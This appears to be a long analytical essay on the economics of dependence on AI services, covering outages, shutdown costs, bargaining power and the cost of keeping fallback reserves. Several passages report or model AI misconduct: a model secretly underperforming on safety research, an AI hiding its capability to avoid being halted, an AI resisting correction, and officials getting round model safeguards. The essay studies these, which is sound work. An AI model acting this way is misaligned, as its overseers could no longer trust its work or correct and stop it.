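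OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to other companies that use the centre, which suggests that a failure could spread through shared computing centres, but nobody has confirmed a common cause.

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* calculates from the companies' own figures that ChatGPT was down for about eight hours in 90 days and Claude for about 13. If their failures were independent and equally likely at any hour, both would be down at once for less than three minutes in 90 days, and an overlap on this scale, an hour and a half, would happen about once in eight years. That is some reason to suspect a link between the outages. But outages probably cluster in busy hours, and users who lost Claude may have added to the load on ChatGPT.

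Services that depend on the same infrastructure can fail together. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services, as Oh, Lee and colleagues note in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026). A second AI supplier is of little use to a business as a backup during an outage like this.

### Four days of doing without

To see how people cope without AI models like ChatGPT, Oh and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. Six were students, and the others included a junior programmer and an English teacher.

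The participants managed, mostly by doing less. One stopped polishing her English emails to professors, and others put tasks off until the study ended or gave them up. The participants went back to ordinary search engines, which now seemed laborious, and to asking other people, which felt like imposing on them, although two found people more helpful than AI. The English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime because finding materials took longer than she expected. Several said they understood their work better when they did it themselves.

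Ten volunteers can't show how common these reactions are, and they had some choice about what to attempt. One said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

### OpenAI pauses its own research

OpenAI has also deliberately stopped some of its own work. In August 2026 Axios reported a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. From 20 September to 1 October the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI adds in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

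OpenAI lost research time during the pauses, while its competitors could keep working. The second pause lasted 11 days, or about 3 percent of a year. The pauses are evidence that a company will accept some loss to deal with a danger it has seen, but no customers lost a service. Pausing research can contain a model that is still in the laboratory with little loss to the company, but it does nothing about a faulty model that offices already use every day.

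### Why a long halt would be different

People can get through a short interruption by postponing work. Suppose an insurance office handles 200 claims a day with AI and 30 without it. A one-day outage leaves 170 claims undone. If the office can then process 100 more claims a week than it receives, it catches up in less than two weeks. A halt of 13 weeks would leave 11,050 claims, which would take more than two years to clear at the same rate. By then, many clients would have switched insurers or sued.

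Users can also switch to another service when only one is down, as Italian programmers could during the ban, but they could not do so if every service were halted.

A long halt does give people time to adapt. They can hire and retrain staff and bring old software back into use, none of which is possible in two hours. The cost per day might rise for some weeks as work piled up, then fall as people adapted. Multiplying the cost of a one-day outage by 90 could therefore give a figure that is much too low or somewhat too high.

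Almond growers can do without bees for most of the year, so their case is a poor guide to the cost of shutting AI services down. There is no time of year when AI services could be shut down as safely, but much of the work people do with them can wait.

### What would stop first

A general shutdown would immediately stop all work that needs a model's answer, from reading claims to helping customers. Ordinary programs that AI had written would keep running. Tasks that agents had half finished would be harder to deal with. If an agent was moving a company's records to a new database, for example, some records would be in the old database and some in the new one, and somebody would have to work out where each record was. An authority could avoid much of this by letting agents finish or undo their current tasks before it shut them down.

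The damage could spread beyond AI's direct users. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a communications failure can delay emergency crews, which in turn prolongs the failure. In some mathematical models, networks that depend on each other collapse more easily than any of them would alone. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that applying this result to real infrastructure requires evidence about the actual connections and safeguards. A shutdown would be much more dangerous in a country where AI ran the power grid than in one where it only drafted the grid operator's reports.

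Computer security would suffer less visibly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, that critical infrastructure often runs on software that nobody has patched for years. They expect AI to help even novices find the flaws. A shutdown would take AI away from defenders who rent it, while attackers with downloaded models could keep using theirs. An authority might have to exempt security teams or accept more break-ins.

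### Bonds and share prices

Investors would also lose money, including many who have never used AI. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips.

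The Bank was assessing existing risks rather than a shutdown, but a shutdown would remove the income meant to repay these debts. At 5 percent, the interest on $300 billion of bonds is $15 billion a year. The largest cloud companies have other businesses and could presumably pay that for a few months. A firm that had borrowed to build one data centre for one AI company might default, leaving its lenders with the loss. If nobody could tell which lenders were exposed, banks might also lend less to businesses unconnected to AI.

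Share prices could fall by much more than the profits lost during the halt. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion a year for 20 years and, for simplicity, value it at $200 billion. A 90-day halt costs it about $2.5 billion. But if the halt convinces investors that there is a 10 percent chance of a permanent ban, the company's value falls by about $20 billion more. The Bank thought share prices already looked high on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

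Not all of this would be a loss to society. The data centres and chips would still exist after the halt, and people could use them for other work. Adding the fall in share prices to the lost output would count some of the damage twice.

### A rough estimate

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the cost of a shutdown to become prohibitive, but they don't estimate it. A simple calculation shows how much an estimate depends on its assumptions. Suppose all AI services stopped for 90 days in an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of America's.

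| Assumption | Loss per day | Loss over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all work is desk work, and its output falls by 6.4 percent | $2.6 billion | $237 billion |
| AI does a tenth of all work, and people can take over a fifth of that | $6.6 billion | $592 billion |
| As in the second row, and each dollar of lost work holds up another dollar's worth | $13.2 billion | $1,184 billion |

The first row applies the result of Bonabi and colleagues to all desk work. Its estimate is probably too low for 2026, because the result comes from a ban on an early version of ChatGPT, when other AI tools were still available. The assumptions in the other two rows are invented. All three rows leave out the financial losses, the cost of putting replacements in place, any harm to people's health, and people's ability to adapt during the 90 days.

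The estimates range from less than 1 percent to about 4 percent of a year's output. Any loss in this range would be serious, but a country could survive it. A collapse would happen only if AI did far more of the work than in these estimates, or if losing it stopped something everybody needs, such as electricity or payments.

### The case that nobody will dare

Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI could become like the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense cost. In their scenario, companies that refuse to rely on AI fall behind those that do. Once AI manages a business, it works so fast that only more AI can keep up, so its role grows from writing emails to supervising departments and supply chains. Eventually people lose the skills to take back control, and removing AI from essential infrastructure risks collapse.

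The first part of this argument is convincing, because a firm that gives up a useful tool on its own will usually lose business. The last part is a forecast with no measurements to support it. The argument is also too pessimistic about its example, the power grid. Blackouts do enormous damage, but hospitals keep backup generators, and engineers plan how to restart the grid.

Their military argument adds a risk that the table leaves out. A country that removed AI from its armed forces could lose to one that hadn't, so no country wants to stop alone. They doubt that governments would keep a voluntary agreement to pause AI development, since each would suspect the others of continuing in secret. A shutdown of public services would be easier to check, because anyone could see whether a chatbot still answered.

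Sienicki and Sienicki's more modest warning is that people may keep the right to stop AI but lose the practical ability to do so. This could happen without a collapse. If whole societies lost that ability, people might gradually lose control over their own future.

Someone would also have to order the shutdown despite opposition from users. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, objections from paying customers led it to reverse the decision in about a day, even though it had removed only one model and had a more capable one ready. A government that halted every model would face far more resistance.

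### The case that it can still be done

Dependence on AI is uneven. A 2024 Microsoft survey, which Oh and colleagues cite, suggested that three quarters of knowledge workers already used AI models at work, but many users could manage without them. Even the heavy users in the diary study got through four days without AI. Much of the work of nurses, electricians and farm workers doesn't involve AI at all. This unevenness does less to limit the cost of a shutdown if the few organisations that can't do without AI are ones everybody else needs, such as payment companies.

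Older methods also survive for now, which is why the Koreans could go back to search engines and colleagues. But methods that few people use may not last.

An authority doesn't have to stop everything at once, either. It could halt one faulty model, or let AI answer questions but forbid it to act without a person's approval. It could close entertainment services first and give hospitals several months to prepare. The Pentagon's seven-month removal of Claude and the six months that GPT-4o's users had before its retirement suggest that more time lowers the cost considerably. But an urgent danger may not allow months, and the most valuable uses may also be the riskiest, as with Australia's beehives. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automatic limits can take effect after a warning, before anyone understands the problem, which might give people time to decide on a wider shutdown.

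People would also accept a much higher cost if they could see the danger. Suppose a 90-day halt costs $237 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that otherwise has a 1 percent chance of happening. The halt is worth its cost only if the disaster would do more than $23.7 trillion of damage. If new evidence a week later raises the chance to 20 percent, that threshold falls to about $1.2 trillion, even though the halt costs the same.

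This is the best reason to expect that a government would act in an emergency, but it applies only to dangers that people notice in time. The Varroa mite had probably been spreading in Australia for months before anyone found it. Tests of an AI model can also miss behaviour that appears only under other conditions, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, and a shutdown can't undo what people have already done on the model's advice.

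## Who gains bargaining power from dependence on AI?

Users who would lose too much by giving up AI may have to accept worse terms from its provider. In the almond trade, beekeepers negotiate the pollination fee, and the bees that do the work can't bargain. For now, AI companies similarly negotiate the terms for work their models do, but a model can read a contract and, in principle, refuse to carry it out. Dependence could therefore give leverage to AI companies now and perhaps to AI systems later.

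### The discount that runs out

One sign of leverage would be a price rise that customers dislike but pay anyway. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use OpenClaw, a tool that runs AI agents, on flat-rate plans. To keep using it, they had to pay for each token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes), according to *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026). Anyone who relied on the tool faced a bill that grew with use. But agents use far more computing power than a person typing questions, and an Anthropic manager said the company hadn't built its subscriptions for that. Costs explain at least part of the increase, as they do for almond pollination fees.

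Another of Anthropic's practices looks more like hold-up. Large businesses get a discount of about 15 percent if they commit to spending a certain amount with the company. The discount ends when the customer reaches the limit in its contract, according to Parekh's (2026) *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch*, a summary of The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. The customer must then sign a new agreement or pay the list price, which is about 18 percent more than the discounted price (100 ÷ 85). By then it may have spent months building Claude into its work. The big cloud companies typically let such discounts continue, and OpenAI gives customers at least a month to negotiate.

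Some customers switched AI suppliers. CodeRabbit, which sells code-review tools, spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI. Six months ago most of that went to Anthropic, and now most of it goes to OpenAI, which has halved the price of its new models for customers who buy through certain intermediaries.

Large customers can make this threat more easily than small ones. Suppose the insurance office in the earlier example would have to spend $80,000 to connect and test a new model, and a rival offers the old discounted price. Switching would save the office 15 percent on usage above its limit, so it would recover the $80,000 within a year only if it bought more than about $533,000 of that usage. A company that buys $5 million above its limit would save $750,000, so it could credibly threaten to leave even if switching cost several times $80,000. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*,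 Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) likewise observe that large business customers can have notable influence over AI providers, while developers who build on one provider's bundled tools can get locked in.

### Anthropic needs its customers too

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage. Much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic, meanwhile, has committed to buying at least $475 billion of computing from cloud companies, and must pay for much of it even if its customers use little. Its position is somewhat like that of a printer who has already installed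 a press, because it has committed the money without knowing whether its customers will stay.

The printer depended on one publisher, but more than 1,000 firms each spent over $1 million with Anthropic in the year to June. A customer that spends $10 million a year provides less than 0.1 percent of the company's revenue, so a quarrel would probably hurt the customer more. Customers have real power over Anthropic only if many might leave around the same time.

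That could happen if a cheaper service were good enough. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a technology executive who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) reports that rising fees have given Chinese developers an opportunity. By September, Amazon, Microsoft and others were offering discounts on their own AI products to customers tired of changing prices, according to The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI*. The Information's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* reports that big customers were renegotiating their annual contracts with AI developers and that some were holding back.

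*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) argues that if customers could switch freely, competing AI providers would cut their prices until none gained anything from serving them. Providers avoid this because customers invest in systems that fit only one model. According to Parekh, Anthropic has told a business partner that its gross margin is about 75 percent, which means that it keeps about $75 of every $100 in sales after paying to run its models. A margin this high doesn't prove that customers are locked in, since they may simply think Claude is better. The margin also leaves out research, and Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in six months.

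Anthropic has been trying to keep its customers longer by offering lower prices to those who sign multiyear contracts that they can't cancel and that require a minimum spend. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says the company has to become so deeply integrated into its clients' work that switching would be almost impossible.

Besanson describes a strategy, "open early, closed late", for an AI company that competes with its own customers. The company serves a software firm well while the firm builds its product, then lets the service get worse once leaving is expensive. Suppose the firm could earn $10 million with another provider but would have to spend $3 million to switch. The AI company can worsen its service until the firm earns only $7 million, and the firm will still have no reason to leave.

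As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own coding tool over rival tools that run on its models. That is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders can't easily see whose requests a provider serves first. By his figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 77 percent of business use of AI models through programming interfaces, so a dissatisfied firm would have few other providers to choose from.

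### Washington can cut customers off

A company might be able to dictate terms to a government that couldn't do without it. But in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the military's dependence on Claude delayed Claude's removal by some months and didn't get Anthropic the terms it wanted.

Governments can also decide whom an AI company may serve. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Within four days the US Commerce Department had blocked foreign access to them, after officials reportedly found ways round their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

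Foreign customers had access to the models for less than a week, so few can have come to depend on them. The same order would do much more damage if it covered a model offices had used for years. The US government could then threaten to cut off another country during a trade dispute, even if the company wanted to keep serving its customers there. In that case, much of the bargaining power from foreign dependence on American AI would belong to the US government.

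Governments also tend to regulate services that people can't do without. Many have controlled what railways and electricity companies charge and required them to serve everyone on similar terms. Besanson proposes comparable duties for AI companies, which would have to give competitors the same quality of service as their own products, disclose how their assistants choose between tools, offer access on non-discriminatory terms, and explain who gets their restricted models and why.

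Rules like these could stop a company from exploiting its customers' dependence, but the customers would still depend on it. Burnat and Davidson cite research suggesting that the cost of complying with AI regulation can increase market concentration, so the rules might also strengthen the largest companies. Enforcing them would require a regulator willing to punish a company whose service much of the country uses.

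### If the system could bargain

AI systems don't own the chips they run on or decide what to charge. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) asks what would happen if AI systems could bargain with people over resources. The paper tests the hope that people and AI will keep needing each other, so that the relationship stays good for both. It treats AI systems as one party and humanity as the other, and infers what each wants from what it reliably does, without assuming that AI systems feel anything.

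The two parties divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x*, and the AI gets the rest. People's welfare is

*u*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−*sx*)

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − *e*^(−1), or about 0.63. AI makes people more productive, so they can now reach the same welfare with less. The share that leaves them exactly as well off as before is *x*_h. If *s* = 2, then *x*_h = 0.5.

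The AI's independence from humans, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without them. At θ = 0 it can do nothing alone, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need people. To keep people productive, the AI must leave them at least a share *x̄*, which pays for things like institutions and infrastructure.

Suppose the AI cares only about its own output. Without people, it gets θ of the most it could produce. If it gives them a share *x* and they keep working, it gets 1 − *x*. It therefore gains from a deal only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. People gain only if *x* is more than *x*_h, and they can keep working only if it is at least *x̄*. A deal can leave both sides better off only if

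θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*_h)

If *s* = 2, *x̄* = 0.05 and θ = 0.3, the AI will give up any share of the resources below 0.7, and people need more than 0.5 to be better off than before. A share of 0.6 raises people's welfare from 0.63 to 0.70 and the AI's output from 30 to 40 percent of its maximum. If θ is 0.6 instead, the AI will give up less than 0.4, which would leave people worse off than before.

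Making the AI ten times as capable doesn't change this result, because it would then produce ten times as much both with people and without them. Making people more productive does help, because at *s* = 10 they need only a tenth of the resources, and a deal that benefits both sides is possible until θ reaches 0.9.

Today's AI needs people to make its chips and keep the power on, so θ is presumably close to 0. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that θ will rise as AI becomes more capable. It might not rise very far if new kinds of work that only people could do kept appearing.

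### What people have left without a deal

People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. In Nash's theory of bargaining, each side can count only on what it would have without an agreement. Mohseni writes δ for the fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people would lose if bargaining failed. If δ = 0.5 and the AI is a very strong bargainer, people accept a deal that leaves them with half the welfare they had before AI, because refusing would be no better. This is true even if the AI can do nothing without them.

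Mohseni expects the loss to come from fighting, or from the AI taking land, energy and materials that people use. Applying the model more broadly, losing the substitutes for AI could be another source, though Mohseni doesn't argue this. If clerks have forgotten how to assess claims and nobody maintains the old software, a breakdown would leave people worse off than before AI, even if the AI took nothing from them.

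The table uses the paper's payoff function to show how this would change the deal, assuming *s* = 2, θ = 0 and equal bargaining power.

| Loss if bargaining fails (δ) | People's share of resources | Welfare compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 121% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 103% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 93% |

The AI's need for people and its bargaining skill are the same in all three rows. People do worse only because they would have less without a deal, as the insurance office did when its clerks could no longer do much of the work. In the last row, they accept a deal that leaves them worse off than if AI had never existed.

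A weakness of this reading is that the model holds δ fixed, although people who lose access to AI can retrain, so their loss would shrink over the years. Their recovery would reduce a patient AI's advantage from being able to wait. Keeping substitutes also can't make the AI need people. If θ is above 0.5 in this example, no exchange will benefit both sides, whatever people can still do for themselves, though with δ at 0 they would keep what they had.

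Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62 percent of them, but when the AI didn't care about people, the two sides reached a deal in only 37 percent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions and aren't probabilities.

### Whoever controls the chips

An AI that couldn't do without human labour might still pay each worker very little if workers compete for jobs. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, the groups undercut each other until each gets only what it would have without a deal. Beekeepers are in a milder version of this position, since hundreds of them compete for growers' business.

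A group that controlled something scarce, such as the supply of advanced chips, would do much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. By the time θ reaches 0.5, everyone else is better off than before AI only if the AI cares a good deal about human welfare. The example also assumes that everyone else is weaker at bargaining and has more to lose, and these two assumptions account for the whole gap between the groups at θ = 0.5.

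If AI remains a tool, the other party in the model is whoever controls it, which might be AI companies or a government. The question is then how much they care about everybody else.

### Trading with AIs

According to Mohseni, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, in the hope that law could keep the relationship between humans and AIs peaceful. Both sides could then gain from repeated trade, and an AI that broke an agreement would lose future business.

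Suppose an AI gains 10 a year from trading with people and could gain 60 once by cheating them, after which trade would end. If it values each year's gain 10 percent less than the previous year's, all its trade from now on is worth 100, so it keeps its promises. But if it comes to need people less and gains only 2 a year, that trade is worth 20, and it gains more by cheating. Mohseni objects that the gains from trade disappear as θ approaches 1. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs for a similar reason, since those AIs may need nothing from people.

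A law could still bind an AI that gained nothing from trade, but something would have to enforce it. Mohseni argues that enforcement would have to come from another AI or from a constraint built into the AI itself. People would then depend on the other AI's goals or on how well engineers had designed the constraint.

Matthew Barnett, however, argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, and that satisfying people who only want to consume takes few resources. Mohseni accepts both points for an AI whose goals have a limit. If such an AI can get everything it wants without affecting what people have, then δ is 0 and people lose nothing when bargaining fails.

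The two disagree mainly about AIs that could always use more. Once θ = 1, everything such an AI gives to people reduces its own output, so it has to care about them to give them anything. Mohseni calculates how much it must care, as a weight α between 0 and 1 on human welfare, with the rest on its own output. The weight must be at least

α = κ*x*_h / (κ*x*_h + 0.63)

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources. With *x*_h at 0.5, α is at least 0.89 for κ = 10 and 0.999 for κ = 1,000. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the required weight gets closer and closer to 1. If people's productivity grew as fast as the AI's, *x*_h would shrink at the same rate and the minimum would stop rising. Barnett's optimism is therefore reasonable if people's needs shrink faster than the AI finds uses for what they have. Nobody can measure that yet, and people still need land, food and energy however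 productive they become.

Mohseni adds that people may want to be able to correct an AI that makes mistakes. An AI with limited goals could feed everybody and still have a reason to resist correction, so even such an AI would need to care somewhat about what people want.

### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose leverage even if no AI bargains for anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's work. Voters and shoppers influence these institutions deliberately, but the need for workers and taxpayers also influences them without anyone intending it. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending, much of it from wages, is about 70 percent of the economy.

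If AI did most of the work, companies would have less reason to pay people, and people would have less money to influence what companies make. Strikes would achieve little, and a government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each firm or country that held back from using AI would risk losing to those that didn't, and the companies that gained most could use their wealth to influence laws.

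Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but have less and less say in what the economy does. Suppose workers earn $60 in an economy of $100. If the economy grows to $1,000 and their share falls to 10 percent, they earn $100. They have more money but direct a much smaller share of the spending. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. If demand from AI tripled the price of land, energy and food, the workers' $100 would buy only as much of these as about $33 does now.

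They forecast a change that doesn't appear in the long record they cite. Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, even as machines took over a great deal of work. They reply that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, and people could move to others that required judgement, but AI may take over those too.

Institutions also look after many people who don't work, such as pensioners, although pensioners vote and most have working relatives. Countries with large oil revenues are perhaps the closest test. Mohseni cites research finding that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Norway has remained a democracy despite having a lot of oil, but it was already one when it found the oil.

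If Kulveit and colleagues are right, making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't solve the problem, because the owners would no longer need everybody else. Shares in AI companies or a guaranteed income could keep people comfortable, and would give them real power if they also controlled how the companies used AI.

### Is doing a bad job a form of bargaining?

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. If people depend on an AI system's work, the system could gain leverage by withholding some of it, as strikers do.

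But strikers say what would bring them back to work. A model that hides its poor work offers the developer nothing to agree to, so it is closer to an employee who dislikes a task and quietly does it badly. Mohseni's looser idea of bargaining doesn't require explicit negotiation. The two sides must have preferences that can differ, each must be able to affect the other, and the result must depend on what each would have if cooperation stopped. Hidden underperformance could count if developers responded by giving the model different tasks. Affecting the other side isn't enough by itself, since bees affect growers by staying in the hive on cold days, and growers plan around it, without any bargaining. Better evidence of bargaining would be a model whose effort rose when its developer granted it something and fell when the developer took it away.

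An AI might also underperform on purpose to avoid being stopped. In Mohseni's model, people halt any AI that they know to be highly capable. Suppose such an AI values continuing at 10, loses 2 by hiding its ability, and has a 50% chance of being caught by tests if it hides. Hiding gains it 3 on average (half of 10, minus 2), so it hides. An AI that shared people's goals would do the same if it valued continuing, so in this model hidden ability isn't evidence of bad intentions. But people who plan to stop an AI once it becomes too capable may not find out when that happens.

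People find it harder to notice that an AI is withholding effort, whatever the reason, when they have lost the skill to do the work themselves. An insurance office whose clerks still assess some claims by hand can compare their decisions with the AI's, but an office with no clerks left would have to rely on client complaints or ask another AI.

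## What keeps withdrawal affordable, and who pays for it?

An insurance office that keeps clerks who can assess claims by hand pays for that ability every year, including the many years when nothing goes wrong. Some preparations are cheaper, but several of them help only when the office loses a single seller.

| Measure | What it improves | Losing one seller | Losing AI as a whole | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
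| Second supplier kept in use | Delay and set-up cost | Helps | No help | Testing two models |
| Downloaded model in reserve | Delay | Helps | No help | Computers and testing |
| Portable data and prompts | Delay and set-up cost | Helps | Helps a little | Record-keeping |
| Staff who regularly work without AI | Fallback capacity | Helps | Helps | Slower work on those days |
| Rehearsed shutdowns | Knowledge of capacity and delay | Helps | Helps if all AI is off | Lost output |
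| Staged deployment | Fallback capacity in the early years | Helps | Helps | Later savings |
| Limits in critical functions | Amount of work at risk | Helps | Helps | Savings given up |

### A second supplier

In the earlier example, testing a new model on the office's 40 workflows cost $60,000. An office that wants to keep a second supplier ready has to repeat much of that testing whenever it changes its workflows or that supplier updates its model. The office will learn more if it gives the second supplier some real work, perhaps a fifth of its claims, because its staff get to know that model's mistakes before they depend on it.

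The two suppliers may still fail together. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that several models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. The office could avoid depending on a cloud provider by keeping a downloaded model on its own computers, but it would have to pay for computers that mostly sit idle. If it plans to rent them in an emergency instead, it may have to compete for them with others who made the same plan.

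Neither arrangement helps if a regulator halts every model that decides claims, though portable records would still help a little, because clerks need a claim's history as much as a new model does. The office's prompts could also serve as a manual for new clerks if the staff write them clearly, since they describe how to treat each kind of claim.

### One day a month without AI

Suppose ten clerks assess 200 claims a day with AI and 60 without it. If they practice working without AI one day a month, they assess 140 fewer claims, about 3 percent of the month's total. The loss grows as the AI improves, but it cannot exceed the whole day's output, which is just under 5 percent of the month's total. The office can also use the day to check the AI's decisions against the clerks'.

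A practice day without AI lets managers measure the office's fallback capacity instead of guessing it. The measurement is accurate only if they also find and turn off the AI inside the accounting software and the email. Moving the work to a second AI supplier for the day would only test the office's ability to switch suppliers. Even a complete one-day shutdown tells managers little about the sixth week of a real one, when clients are angry and the backlog is large.

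The office can also introduce AI in stages, starting with claims for broken windows and leaving disputed house fires to the clerks for another year or two. It saves less money at first but, like an office that postpones dismissals, keeps its experienced clerks while it learns the service's faults.

### Pilots, nurses and engineers

Airlines have long worried about whether pilots can take over from an autopilot. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while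 the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

The study was small and didn't assign anyone to practise, so it didn't test whether drills work. But assessing claims is nearly all thinking, so if the same pattern holds, the clerks should spend their practice days on disputed fire claims rather than on the routine steps, which they are less likely to forget.

*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned hospital staff to short resuscitation sessions at different intervals. After a year, 58 percent of those who trained monthly performed excellently, compared with 26 percent of those who trained every three months and 15 percent of those who trained once a year. Chest compressions are a short physical routine, so the best interval for claims may be quite different. Still,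 a company that rehearses a shutdown once a year shouldn't assume that its staff will remember much of it.

Practice also helps only if the older tools still exist. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, which they could do because the substations still had manual controls. An insurance office that has scrapped its old claims software has no such fallback, even if its clerks remember the work well.

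### The insurance sum

A reserve that costs *c* a year is worth keeping if

*c* < *p* × (*W*₀ − *W*₁)

where *p* is the chance of having to withdraw the service in a given year, *W*₀ is the withdrawal cost without the reserve and *W*₁ is the cost with it.

After five years, the office in the earlier example could do 26 percent of the work without AI and needed 180 days to find a replacement, so withdrawal cost $13,281. Suppose regular practice would raise its fallback capacity to 50 percent, and an agreement with retired clerks would cut the delay to 90 days. The last column is based on a 5 percent yearly chance of withdrawal.

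| Preparation | Withdrawal cost | Reduction | Most it is worth paying per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $13,281 | | |
| Practice | $9,000 | $4,281 | $214 |
| Retired clerks on call | $6,641 | $6,640 | $332 |
| Both | $4,500 | $8,781 | $439 |

The two together are worth less than the sum of their separate values, because each reduces what the other can save. The $439 is about 6 percent of the $7,300 a year that the AI service saves the office. A modest reserve might cost that little, but a full staff of clerks would cost more.

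The objection that reserves waste money is therefore a good one against large reserves, and it is stronger if withdrawal is rarer. Nobody has good figures for *p*. Financial firms in the European Union reported 3,383 major computer incidents in 2025, or about 0.18 per firm, according to Katten's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA*. Most of these firms presumably kept using the same services. If one incident in 20 had forced a firm to give up a service for months, *p* would be 0.9 percent, and both preparations together would be worth only $79 a year.

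The value of these preparations also depends on what the office is likely to lose. Suppose its 5 percent risk is a 4 percent chance of losing its seller and a 1 percent chance of losing AI as a whole. If a second supplier covers the first risk, the practice days and the retired clerks help only with the second and are worth $88 a year. The office might then sensibly give them up. A second supplier can therefore make an office safer from the loss of any one company while making it more dependent on AI.

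Permanent limits on AI are harder to justify for ordinary work. Reserving 30 percent of claims for people would cost the office $2,190 a year in lost savings. If people could take over the same share of the remaining claims as before, the limit would reduce the withdrawal cost by $3,984, which is worth only $199 a year at a 5 percent risk. But if a day without the service did 20 times as much damage, the limit would be worth $3,984 a year, more than it costs. That is a reason to restrict AI in running a power grid or an emergency line, but not in most offices.

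Slowing adoption can also harm people. If an AI system finds tumours that doctors miss, a hospital that delays using it to protect its doctors' skills will miss some of those tumours. The hospital might do better to adopt the system at once and have its doctors practise without it on old scans.

### Who benefits from a reserve

The office's calculation leaves out the effect on everyone else. In the earlier example of 50 offices competing for recruiters, an office that dismissed its clerks cost the others almost as much as it expected to lose itself. If the same is true here, a reserve worth $439 a year to the office is worth about $860 to all the offices together. If the reserve costs $300, the office will keep it for its own benefit. If it costs $600, the office will drop it, even though it is worth more than that to the offices together. If it costs $1,000, it costs more than it is worth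 to all of them.

So private firms keep too little in reserve only when the cost of the reserve falls between the two values. The gap between those values is probably wider than this example suggests, because an office's reserve also makes it easier for a regulator to stop an unsafe service, and much of that benefit goes to clients and the public.

Bargaining has the opposite effect, because in the earlier negotiation with a single AI company, the fee fell by $50 for every extra $100 of work that the clerks could do alone. The lower fee only moves money from the seller to the office, but it gives the office a selfish reason to keep clerks who would be useful in an emergency.

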